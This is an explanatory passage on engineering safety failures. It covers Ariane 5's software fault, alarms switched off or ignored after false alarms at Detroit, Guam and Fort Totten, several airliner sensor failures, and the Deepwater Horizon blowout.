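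The alignment function had no purpose once the rocket was moving. On earlier Arianes it kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that ground equipment had time to take back control if controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds. Otherwise the units would have needed a normal realignment, which took 45 minutes or more, long enough to miss a short launch window. Controllers used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The Board presumed that they had not wanted to change a program that worked. On flight 501 the function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after it made both units fail.

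Tests could have revealed the problem. The supplier tested the real units rigorously, but not with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers elsewhere ran many simulations of complete Ariane 5 flights, but used software models in place of the units. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the units had already qualified on their own and partly because the test electronics could not match their precision. The Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the engineers should have given up some accuracy to test the whole system together.

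### The argument over what went wrong

The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the units' software and also called the reviews and tests inadequate. Computer scientists and engineers disagreed for years about which of these mattered most.

Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer, in *Design by Contract* (1997), called the Ariane 5 failure a "reuse specification error". They thought it reasonable to omit a check on a value that analysis had shown to be safe, and they did not chiefly blame testing, since nobody can test everything. They objected that the 16-bit limit appeared only in an obscure part of a document. If the programmers had written it into the code as a condition, or "contract", anyone reusing the module would have known what to verify. Meyer had a stake in this remedy because he had designed Eiffel, a programming language built around such contracts.

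In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software for military aircraft at Lockheed Martin, doubted that a contract would have helped. He noticed that the sample contract in the article he was criticizing was wrong. It tested a number that was already an integer, but Ariane's program had failed while converting the number to an integer. Even a correct contract would have needed a reviewer who knew the new trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the specification. Garlington had much more confidence in an integrated test, which would have exposed the fault without any change to the code. Jézéquel replied that the article was far less ambitious than Garlington supposed.

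Le Lann denied that this was a software failure, arguing that the program had correctly carried out the instructions its programmers were given and that the rocket would still have crashed if engineers had built the same conversion, with the same limit, into a chip. Le Lann's later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, traced the crash to one omission by those responsible for the whole rocket, who had not told the software engineers that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. Peter Ladkin's research group at Bielefeld University wrote in *The Ariane 5 Failure* that it found this argument compelling.

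Le Lann is right that the programmers could not have been expected to work out what a new rocket needed, but goes too far in claiming a single cause. The flight would probably also have survived if the variable had been protected or if the units had kept sending estimates. Garlington's case for testing has the strongest evidence, because the Board reproduced the failure by simulating the units' software with the real trajectory. The missing trajectory also explains why so many seemingly independent precautions failed together. The specification left it out, so the supplier did not test for it, and reviewers working from the same documents had little reason to question the limit.

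For the next two Ariane 5 flights, engineers switched off the alignment function after lift-off, and the guidance units did not fail in this way again. The change removed the trigger, but the two units were still identical, so any other design error in their software could still have disabled both.

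## Warnings that were switched off or ignored after too many false alarms, 1987 to 2009

Therac-25 operators pressed "P" to carry on because nearly every stoppage they saw was harmless. People can develop this habit even with a very accurate detector if the hazard is rare, because safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones and most alarms can still be false. False alarms were part of the reason a warning had been disabled before an airliner crashed in Guam in 1997, and they obscured another before two trains collided in Washington in 2009. They may also have contributed to a crash at Detroit in 1987, but investigators could not establish whether they did.

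### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks. A detector catches 99 per cent of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe checks. A million checks will include about 100 hazards and 999,900 safe conditions. The detector sounds for 99 of the hazards and for 9,999 of the safe conditions, so the share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.0098, or about 1 in 100

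An operator who investigates dozens of alarms and finds nothing may decide that the detector is broken, even though it is working as specified.

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the reading at which the alarm sounds. But a weak hazard can produce the same reading as an unusual but safe condition, so raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more hazards. The table shows the same detector at three thresholds over a million checks. It assumes that readings in safe and hazardous conditions follow two bell curves of the same width.

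| False-alarm rate | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.1% | 94 | 6 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 82 | 18 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

An alarm protects people only if someone responds to it, so the lowest threshold (the first row) is not necessarily the safest, even though it misses the fewest hazards. If operators responded to every alarm at the highest threshold but to only 80 per cent at the lowest, they would act on 82 hazards at the highest threshold and 79 at the lowest.

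### Northwest 255, August 1987

Pilots extend flaps at the back of an airliner's wings and slats at the front to give it extra lift at take-off. On 16 August 1987 the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with both retracted. The aircraft barely climbed and hit a light pole about half a mile beyond the runway. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. With the flaps and slats set correctly, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by 600 feet, according to the NTSB's *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC, Detroit Metropolitan Wayne County Airport* (1988).

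Two safeguards should have caught the mistake. The flaps were the first item on the taxi checklist, and a take-off warning should have sounded a horn and spoken the words "flaps" and "slats" when the pilots advanced the throttles. The crew did not run the checklist properly. The first officer normally lowered the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi, but was busy copying new airport information and checking whether the aircraft was light enough for a newly assigned runway. The NTSB thought that both pilots assumed the flaps had been set. The take-off warning also failed to sound.

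Investigators used the cockpit voice recorder to work out why the take-off warning had not sounded. As the aircraft came close to stalling, two channels should have played the word "stall" almost together, each from a different recording. Sound analysis found only one of the recordings on the tape. The missing channel shared a power supply with the take-off warning. The supply worked when investigators tested it, and a relay that would have latched after an internal failure had not latched. The NTSB therefore concluded that no electricity had been reaching the supply, and it traced the interruption to a circuit breaker called P-40.

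The board could not determine what had happened at the P-40 breaker. The crash had broken it, and the part containing the reset mechanism was missing. McDonnell Douglas had told airlines between 1981 and 1983 that breakers of this type sometimes looked closed but passed no current. Investigators tested 19 breakers from the same warning system on other Northwest aircraft, and three failed in this way. However, the remains of P-40 showed none of the defects that the manufacturer had described.

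Somebody could also have pulled the breaker to silence a nuisance alarm. Earlier that evening, a pilot riding in the cockpit heard the words "flaps, flaps" when the captain added power to turn off the runway at Saginaw. This suggests that the warning still had power about two hours before the crash and could sound when nobody was trying to take off, but it does not show that anyone pulled the breaker.

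The pilots had no obvious sign that the warning was not working. Its "fail" light came on only for faults inside the unit, not for a loss of power. The manufacturer had wrongly stated in its safety analysis that the light would come on in both cases, and the Detroit Free Press reported that training simulators worked that way. Pilots could therefore have learned to rely on the light to alert them to a power loss.

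An engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the analysis, testified that the agency would have approved a correct version too. The FAA considered the warning non-essential because pilots had other ways to check the flaps. But these depended on the same crew remembering to check, and the warning existed for crews who forgot. Two weeks after the crash, McDonnell Douglas advised airlines to test the warning before every departure, and they all did. The NTSB recommended modifying the fail light.

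### Korean Air 801, August 1997

At Guam, somebody undoubtedly disabled the warning on purpose. The FAA's minimum safe altitude warning system compares an aircraft's reported altitude with the lowest safe altitude for its position. If the aircraft is too low, it alerts a controller, who can have the crew told by radio. Because the system uses equipment and people outside the aircraft, a mistake in the cockpit should not affect it.

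On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 approached Guam in bad weather. The part of the landing system that gives vertical guidance was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent in stages. They flew too low and hit Nimitz Hill. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately, and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it.

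Investigators found that the altitude warning had been ineffective over almost all of Guam's airspace since staff prepared new settings in March 1993. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes this as an intentional change to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. The new settings confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The area of that ring was

π × (55² − 54²) = about 342 square nautical miles

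A full circle of the same outer radius covers about 9,503 square nautical miles, so the warning still worked in less than 4 per cent of it. Guam is about 30 miles long, so the whole ring lay well offshore. The system could not warn of an aircraft descending towards a hill near the airport, which was the most important thing for it to detect.

The NTSB thought a working system would probably have made a difference, because controllers would have had time to pass on an alert and the crew would have had time to avoid the accident. Its findings, reproduced by the FAA (2022), list the inhibition as a contributing factor. Investigators quoted by FlightGlobal were more cautious, saying the faulty warning did not cause the crash but a working one could have helped prevent it. These positions are compatible, since the crew's error began the sequence and the warning was a separate chance to stop it.

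The FAA attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns". That explains why staff wanted fewer alerts, but not why the system stayed almost useless for more than four years. The NTSB called both the agency's management of the system and its quality assurance inadequate. After the crash, the FAA inspected 191 of these systems in the United States and found errors at Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Florence, South Carolina.

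### Fort Totten, June 2009

The alarms on the Washington Metro stayed on, but there were too many for the staff to use. The railway's automatic train control divides the track into blocks, each with its own track circuit. A transmitter at one end of the block sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, it energises a relay, and the system treats the block as vacant. A train's wheels and axles divert the signal, so the relay de-energises and the system treats the block as occupied. The design is meant to be fail-safe, because a lost signal also makes the block look occupied.

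The dangerous failure is a false signal that keeps the relay energised when a train is present. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how this happened near Fort Totten station. An amplifier in the transmitter produced stray pulses, which travelled through a metal equipment rack to the receiver and resembled the genuine signal. On 17 June 2009 a crew replaced a component of the circuit and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the circuit register as vacant. At the higher setting, the pulses were strong enough to make it register as vacant even when a train was present.

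Over the next five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train that crossed it. An undetected train received no speed command, which its equipment treated as an instruction to stop, but each train had enough momentum to coast into the next block, where it was detected again. On 22 June a train following closely behind another entered the block at about 25 mph and stopped entirely inside it. The system then commanded the next train to accelerate to 55 mph. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train from its operator, who applied the emergency brake too late. She and eight passengers died.

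Software at the control centre had been reporting problems with the circuit. Across the network, it raised about 5,000 alarms a week for blocks that seemed occupied with no train nearby, and about 3,000 for blocks that seemed vacant beneath a train. That was about one alarm every 75 seconds, and roughly 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms. Metro classed them as minor, so the software deleted each one after 60 seconds if no controller had acknowledged it.

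The flickering circuits also made the software display more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week. To remove them, the software deleted any train from the screen, without an alarm, if all signs of that train were missing for 30 seconds. A real train standing undetected could be deleted in the same way.

The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and did not expect them to have foreseen the collision. Even attentive controllers would have struggled to stop it in the last minute. Their screens were not designed for preventing collisions and relied on the same track circuits as the automatic protection, so the fault affected both. The alarms would have been more useful for getting the circuit repaired during the previous five days. Metro opened a work order on 17 June, but nobody acted on it. Technicians found the circuit flickering and still considered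 it safe, because it had passed a test at the one end where it could still detect a train.

Metro already had better ways to find this fault. In 2005 two operators near Rosslyn station had braked by hand to avoid trains the system had failed to detect. Engineers responded with a test in the middle of the circuit. They also wrote software that searched past records for any block that became vacant less than three seconds after the next one became occupied. A four-car train could not have cleared the block that quickly. None of the technicians interviewed in 2009 knew of the new test. Managers said that staff ran the software at least monthly, but Metro had no records of this. The NTSB cited the failure to adopt the test across the network as part of the probable cause.

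### How people respond to false alarms

In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. "Use" is choosing to turn it on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing it, commonly because of false alarms. "Abuse" is when designers or managers automate a task without proper regard for the effect on the people involved. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the hazard is.

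The Metro's controllers fit the description of disuse, but that term puts too much of the responsibility on them. Managers had accepted thousands of alarms a week without making clear what anyone should do about them, which is closer to abuse. The operator of the second train, unlike the controllers, had probably come to trust the automation, in the NTSB's view, because it had so often stopped and restarted her train correctly.

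Experiments support the idea that false alarms weaken people's responses, but their results differ on how much this matters. Dixon and colleagues (2007) asked 32 students to do a tracking task while watching for faults in a simulated system. Some had no automated aid, some had a perfect one, and others had one of two flawed aids. The first detected only 20 per cent of faults but gave no false alarms, while the second was prone to false alarms. The second hurt overall performance more. Students became less ready to act when it sounded and trusted it less when it was silent.

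In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a task like flying while an alert helped them watch for conflicting air traffic. As false alerts became more frequent, they too complied less, but they did better at the flying task. The researchers concluded that some extra false alerts were justified because an aid that missed conflicts was harmful, and they favoured a ratio of about four false alerts to each miss. Neither result transfers easily to a control room, because laboratory participants meet real faults often enough to learn from them, whereas a controller may work for years without seeing a real alarm of the most serious kind.

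### When to switch an alarm off

There are good reasons to silence an alarm that is nearly always wrong. It distracts people from other work and may teach them to ignore better alarms that sound similar. If nobody responds to it, managers are also counting on a safeguard they do not have. The same reasoning led Uber to delay automatic braking in its test cars, and was behind the inhibited general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

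This argument is weak for Guam because staff made too large a change, removing useful alerts along with the nuisance ones. A narrower exclusion around the places that produced false alerts might have left the approach protected. The NTSB's criticism of the FAA's quality assurance also suggests that someone other than the people bothered by the alarm should check what protection remains.

At Fort Totten the NTSB wanted better detection, not just fewer alarms. It had urged Metro to analyse train positions in real time and generate an alert whenever the system lost track of a train. Metro began running its search software twice a day and developing a version that took account of train length and acceleration and ignored ghost trains. The extra information could reduce false alarms without raising the alert threshold, because it helps to distinguish a missing train from a flickering circuit.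 The NTSB also wanted engineers to follow up the alerts and Metro to remove all the faulty type of equipment, since even a perfect alert would sound only after the system had lost track of a train.

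## Airliner sensors that failed alike and crews left to sort it out, 2008 to 2014

At Fort Totten, no second sensor contradicted the faulty track circuit. Airliners usually carry two or three of each important sensor, so that computers can compare the readings and discard a bad one. But on three Airbus flights between 2008 and 2014, ice blocked several matching sensors at about the same time. On a Boeing 737 in 2009, the autothrottle acted on a false reading from one altimeter while the autopilot used a good one. Three of the four aircraft crashed.

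### Majority voting

A computer with two sensors can tell that they disagree, but not which of them is wrong. A third sensor makes majority voting possible: the computer keeps the readings that agree and ignores the odd one out. Suppose that each sensor goes wrong on 1 flight in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that at least two go wrong on the same flight is

3 × (1/1,000)² × 999/1,000 + (1/1,000)³ = about 3 in 1,000,000

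The first term includes a factor of 3 because three pairs are possible. As with any redundant system, a shared cause of failure makes the true figure far worse.

Voting can also make a computer reject the one sensor that is right. An aircraft's angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, measured by small vanes on the outside of the aircraft. If the angle becomes too steep, the air stops following the wing, and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Suppose the true angle is 13° but two of the three vanes have frozen at 4°. If the computer takes the middle reading, it gets 4°. If it instead rejects any reading more than 5° from the average, which is 7°, it keeps the two frozen vanes' readings, which are 3° away, and rejects the correct one, which is 6° away.

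The numbers and the limit are invented, but the Airbus A320 family uses the second method, according to Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015). As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass the check, the flight-control computers use only those two. The same three readings would appear if the true angle were 4° and the third sensor had broken, so no calculation on the readings alone can tell the two cases apart. Frozen vanes are especially likely to agree, because two that freeze together in steady flight both stop at the angle that was correct at the time.

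### XL Airways 888T, November 2008

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, in southern France, for checks before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Two XL Airways pilots flew it while an Air New Zealand pilot sat behind them and followed the list of checks. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, a summary by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

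Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft without protecting its angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation, the maintenance manual required them to tape over the gaps around the sensors. Water got into at least two of the three sensors and froze at about 32,000 feet, because the heaters warmed the vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies. Sensors 1 and 2 stuck within two minutes of each other at 4.2° and 3.8°, both normal angles for cruising, while sensor 3 kept working.

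An A320's computers, which move the control surfaces in response to the pilots' sidesticks, normally prevent a stall. Under the usual set of rules, called normal law, they respond to a high angle of attack by applying full thrust and halting the automatic trim, which adjusts the tail. Even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back, they hold the angle just below a stall. The crew planned to demonstrate these protections by slowing down enough to trigger them. But the computers were using angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2, which still read about 4°, so the protections never came on.

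The cockpit displays made the problem harder to see because the computers used the same frozen sensors to calculate the minimum speeds on the pilots' airspeed scales. These minimum speeds fell in proportion to the aircraft's own speed, according to BEA findings reproduced on James Albright's aviation website, so the mark the pilots were waiting to reach moved down as they slowed. The programme of checks listed minimum speeds for each weight, which did not depend on the sensors. When the captain asked for the figures, the Air New Zealand pilot told him only to slow down until the protection activated.

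One cross-check detected the fault. The aircraft estimated its weight in two ways, one from the angle of attack and the other from its take-off weight and the fuel it had burned. When the two estimates disagreed, a cockpit screen displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. The comparison caught the fault that voting had missed because the fuel-based estimate did not depend on the frozen vanes.

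Airbus's manual for such flights specified an altitude of about 14,000 feet for this check and a crew that included a test pilot. Neither XL Airways pilot had trained for check flights. A controller had refused their requests to perform manoeuvres in ordinary airspace, so they rearranged the programme as they went and began slowing down at about 4,000 feet, on the approach to Perpignan. The stall warning, which was using sensor 3, sounded at 2,910 feet and 99 knots.

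The captain applied full thrust and then pushed the stick forward, as airlines taught. But as the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, because the protection that should have stopped it was inactive. The thrust pushed the nose up further. The computers then changed to direct law, in which pilots have to trim by hand, and displayed a message saying so. Nobody touched the trim wheel, and the captain did not reduce thrust for long enough to regain control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

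The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control during an improvised demonstration of protections that the blocked sensors had disabled. It listed the low height and the rinsing of the aircraft without protecting the sensors among the contributing factors. The low height probably mattered most, because the crew needed time to discover the trim problem. The crew had also planned to end the test when the protection activated, although Airbus's manual required them to allow for a failure of the system they were testing and to decide beforehand when to stop.

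### Turkish Airlines 1951, February 2009

The Boeing 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The older version of the aircraft's autothrottle, which controls engine power, normally used the left altimeter and switched to the right one only if the left marked its own reading as faulty. *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the Dutch Safety Board's full report on the accident, traces this arrangement to the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side.

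As Turkish Airlines flight 1951 approached Amsterdam, the left altimeter read −8 feet and marked the reading as valid. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat with the right autopilot, which got the correct height from the right altimeter. The autothrottle had a "retard flare" mode, which closes the throttles just before touchdown. The mode required a height below 27 feet, flaps beyond 12.5°, an active speed mode and an aircraft not holding or moving to a selected altitude. At about 2,000 feet the crew selected a rate of descent, which met the last remaining condition.

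The engines went to idle. The autopilot kept the aircraft on the glide path, the correct line of descent to the runway, but without thrust it could do this only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. Both systems worked as designed with the heights they received, but nothing compared those heights.

The crew had some warning that the altimeter was faulty. During the descent the landing-gear alarm sounded several times because the altimeter read −8 feet, as if the aircraft were landing with its wheels up. The captain said "radio altimeter", and another pilot mentioned the fault less than a minute and a half before the crash. But the manuals suggested that the right-hand systems were in control when the right autopilot was on. None of them explained that the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter, so the pilots had no way of knowing this.

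They could still have noticed the falling speed. Both main displays showed "RETARD". At 10:25:23, at about 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected. At 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and flashed. But controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it had to descend to the glide path from above, and idling engines are normal in that situation. The captain was still going through the landing checklist with the first officer, whom he was training. The third pilot, who was there to catch mistakes during the training, was busy exchanging messages with the cabin crew. The airline's rules required them to abandon the approach if they had not finished preparing by 1,000 feet, but they carried on.

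The stick shaker, which vibrates the control columns to warn of a stall, came on at 10:25:47, when the aircraft was at 460 feet. The first officer immediately pushed the throttles forward. The captain took over, probably interrupting him, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. By the time a pilot applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Board thought that an immediate and correct response to the stick shaker would have kept the aircraft flying.

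Boeing already knew this could happen. In 2003 an airline had reported two approaches on which negative heights set off the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. In June 2004, after statistical analysis and simulator tests, a Boeing safety board reviewed the reports and concluded there was no safety problem. As far as the Dutch investigators could determine, the board thought a false height was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots would have enough warning to intervene. Earlier that year, Boeing had told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if an altimeter was out of order before departure, but it gave no equivalent instruction for a failure in flight.

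Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from an alert that pilots can recognise, and this fault produced none. It also argued that an aircraft carries a second altimeter so that it can keep operating if the first fails. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weak, since the autothrottle used the second altimeter only when the first signalled that it had failed. The Board suggested a bulletin explaining the connection to pilots, and Boeing could not say why it had not issued one in 2004.

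Boeing's statistics also rested on incomplete reports. Data from the accident aircraft showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights, and pilots had recorded only a few of them. On the two days before the crash, false heights set off the retard mode on the same aircraft. Both crews disconnected the automation and landed safely, but did not record the fault because it had not recurred on the return flight or could not be reproduced on the ground. Boeing estimated that altimeters on this generation of 737 gave false heights without a failure warning 456 times worldwide in 2008. It received two reports that year of the retard mode coming on. Boeing was relying on pilots to handle the fault, but those who did so without reporting it made it look rarer than it was.

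From 2006, new aircraft had autothrottle software that blocked the mode if the two altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. The software was incompatible with about 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, and tests after the crash showed that it did not always work. The Board asked regulators to ensure that the autothrottle was improved, to consider a spoken or other audible low-speed warning, and to require pilots to practise stall recovery regularly. Boeing nevertheless later designed MCAS, the 737 MAX software, to rely on a single angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor.

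### Air France 447, June 2009

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board (Flight Safety Foundation, 2012). Its airspeed readings came from three pitot tubes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air. All three were the same type and were in the same cloud, and ice crystals probably blocked them despite their heaters.

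Unlike the frozen vanes on the XL Airways flight, the blocked tubes gave inconsistent readings, so the computers could detect a problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the computers rejected the air data and disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle. They also switched to alternate law, which has fewer protections and did not prevent a stall on this flight. This was a reasonable response to unreliable data, but it left two co-pilots to fly the aircraft by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes the main events that followed.

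| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects at about 35,000 feet. A co-pilot takes control and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins as the aircraft nears 38,000 feet. The co-pilot keeps pulling. |
| About 2:11:40 | The captain returns to the cockpit. |
| About 2:11:45 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled. |
| About 2:12:15 | The co-pilot lowers the nose slightly and the warning starts again. |
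| 2:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea, with its nose still up. |

The stall warning depended on both airspeed and angle of attack. Angle-of-attack vanes need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so the computers ignored them when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which helped prevent false warnings. In the stall, however, the aircraft was falling so steeply that the measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots, and the warning stopped even though the angle of attack was more than 40°. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the way to recover, the measured airspeed rose and the warning returned, and pulling back could stop it again.

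The BEA found that neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure there. The crew never applied that procedure, which called for known pitch and engine power settings that keep an aircraft flying safely without an airspeed reading. Stall training had also been brief and usually took place at low altitude, where pilots learned to respond mainly by adding power.

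The case for crew error on Air France 447 is strong. The aircraft was in level flight when the autopilot disconnected, and the pitot tubes cleared within about a minute. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that the BEA put "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" second in its sequence of causes. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely, though the BEA found that many of them had not followed the procedure either.

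Critics of the design point out that the pitot tubes were already known to be weak. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France had recognised the problem and began fitting new ones on 30 May, two days before the crash. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had analysed earlier icing events and confirmed how serious they were, but did not require the change. The pilots got no clear message that their airspeed readings disagreed. The A330's two sidesticks move independently, so one pilot could not feel that the other was pulling back.

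The stall warning was working as intended when the aircraft entered the stall, so its later behaviour cannot explain why the co-pilot kept pulling during those 54 seconds. Poor training and the shock of the disconnection explain that better. The warning's design is more to blame for what happened after 2:11:45, when the correct action brought the warning back. The BEA recommended that pilots practise manual flying and stalls at high altitude, and that regulators review how the warning behaved at very low measured speeds and consider showing pilots the angle of attack directly.

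### Lufthansa 1829, November 2014

On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. This time the frozen sensors made the computers intervene when there was no danger. Spain's investigators passed the case to Germany's BFU, whose interim report describes the sequence of events.

Sensors 1 and 2 stuck at a corrected angle of about 4.5° about eight minutes after take-off. This was harmless at first, but stall protection comes on at a smaller angle as an aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. By 8:03 that angle had fallen to 4.2°, below the stuck reading. The pilots saw the minimum speeds on their displays rising unusually quickly. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers treated the aircraft as close to a stall and pushed the nose down.

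The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled it fully back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing roughly 4,000 feet. Meanwhile the computers had compared the three sensors and rejected the data from sensor 3, the only one that was right.

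The commander had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew confirmed that their airspeed was correct by checking it against the handbook's values for pitch and power, the same kind of check that could have helped the crew of Air France 447. The handbook had no procedure for the Lufthansa crew's situation. The aircraft had automatically sent the readings from its three AOA sensors to Lufthansa's technicians, and the crew began exchanging text messages with them.

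The onboard fault message identified sensor 3, and the technicians first suggested switching off its air data unit if necessary. The crew tried this at 8:36, saw no change and switched the unit back on. At 8:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen instead. They then suggested that switching off unit 2 might be enough, and the crew did so at 8:59. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had only one source. They changed to alternate law, and the stall protection stopped. The autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

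The crew recovered partly because they were high enough to lose 4,000 feet, whereas the XL Airways pilots stalled below 3,000 feet. They also had about 55 minutes after the upset to reach a solution, compared with the XL Airways crew's 62 seconds, and people on the ground who could examine all three readings. Skill mattered too, but the commander's full pull on the stick might not have worked at a higher speed. Airbus later warned that, with sensors blocked in this way, the nose could keep dropping even when a pilot held the stick fully back.

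On 8 December Airbus issued a procedure telling crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened, to disable the protection. EASA made the procedure compulsory the next day and required airlines to inform crews before their next flight. Similar instructions covered the A330 and A340. Airbus described the procedure as provisional while it worked on a permanent solution. Investigators had examined all three sensors at the manufacturer and found no damage, contamination or defect that explained why two had frozen. The BFU was still trying to establish how often sensors stuck in flight.

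## One event that defeated several safeguards at Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, 2010 and 2011

Ice on the Airbus flights blocked sensors of the same type, but an explosion or a flood can disable different kinds of equipment at once, as the fire at Browns Ferry did in 1975. In April 2010, explosions on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon cut its crew off from the device that should have sealed the well below. Eleven months later, a tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency power equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Most of that equipment was in working order until the water arrived, whereas several of the rig's safeguards had broken earlier without anyone noticing.

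### Deepwater Horizon, April 2010

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig was closing off the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico so that a production facility could extract its oil later. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned and operated the rig. Oil and gas rose up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked for 87 days.

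| Safeguard | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | Seal the bottom of the well | It did not seal |
| Pressure test | Show whether the cement held | The crew misread the result |
| Monitoring of flow | Reveal oil and gas entering the well | The crew missed the signs for about 50 minutes |
| Blowout preventer | Close the well at the seabed | One part leaked, one sealed the well and one reopened it |
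| Gas detection and alarms | Warn people and prompt a shutdown | Alarms reached the bridge, but nobody stopped the engines |
| Emergency disconnect | Seal the well and free the rig | The explosions had cut off its power |

Nobody knows exactly why the cement failed. The crew could have discovered the failure in a "negative" test, which lowers the pressure in the well to see whether oil and gas flow in. The first test showed an unexplained pressure difference between the drill pipe and another line. According to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), the crew attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded. They repeated the test on the other line, saw no flow for 30 minutes and accepted the cement as sound.

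They then began replacing the heavy drilling mud, whose weight held back the oil and gas, with seawater. According to a computer simulation in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the flow began at about 8:51 p.m. By 9:09 it was strong enough to show clearly, but the driller did not notice an odd pressure reading until 9:31. A crew that believes the cement has just passed a test has less reason to suspect a leak, so the mistake over the test probably weakened the monitoring too. In March, the same rig had taken about 30 minutes to detect an influx, and BP had not investigated the delay.

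The blowout preventer was a stack of valves on the seabed. At about 9:43 the crew closed its upper annular preventer, a rubber ring that squeezes around the drill pipe. It leaked, probably because the flow had eroded the rubber. At about 9:47 they closed a pipe ram, which also seals around the pipe but shuts faster, and this stopped the flow. But oil and gas had already passed the preventer and were rising to the rig. The crew sent them to a separator that was far too small. Gas spread over the decks, and the first explosion came at about 9:49.

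### The inhibited alarm and the engines

Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the alarm system had been "inhibited" for at least a year. In this mode, a detector alerted the control panel but did not sound the general alarm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams said managers wanted to keep false alarms from waking the crew at night. He had complained about this repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

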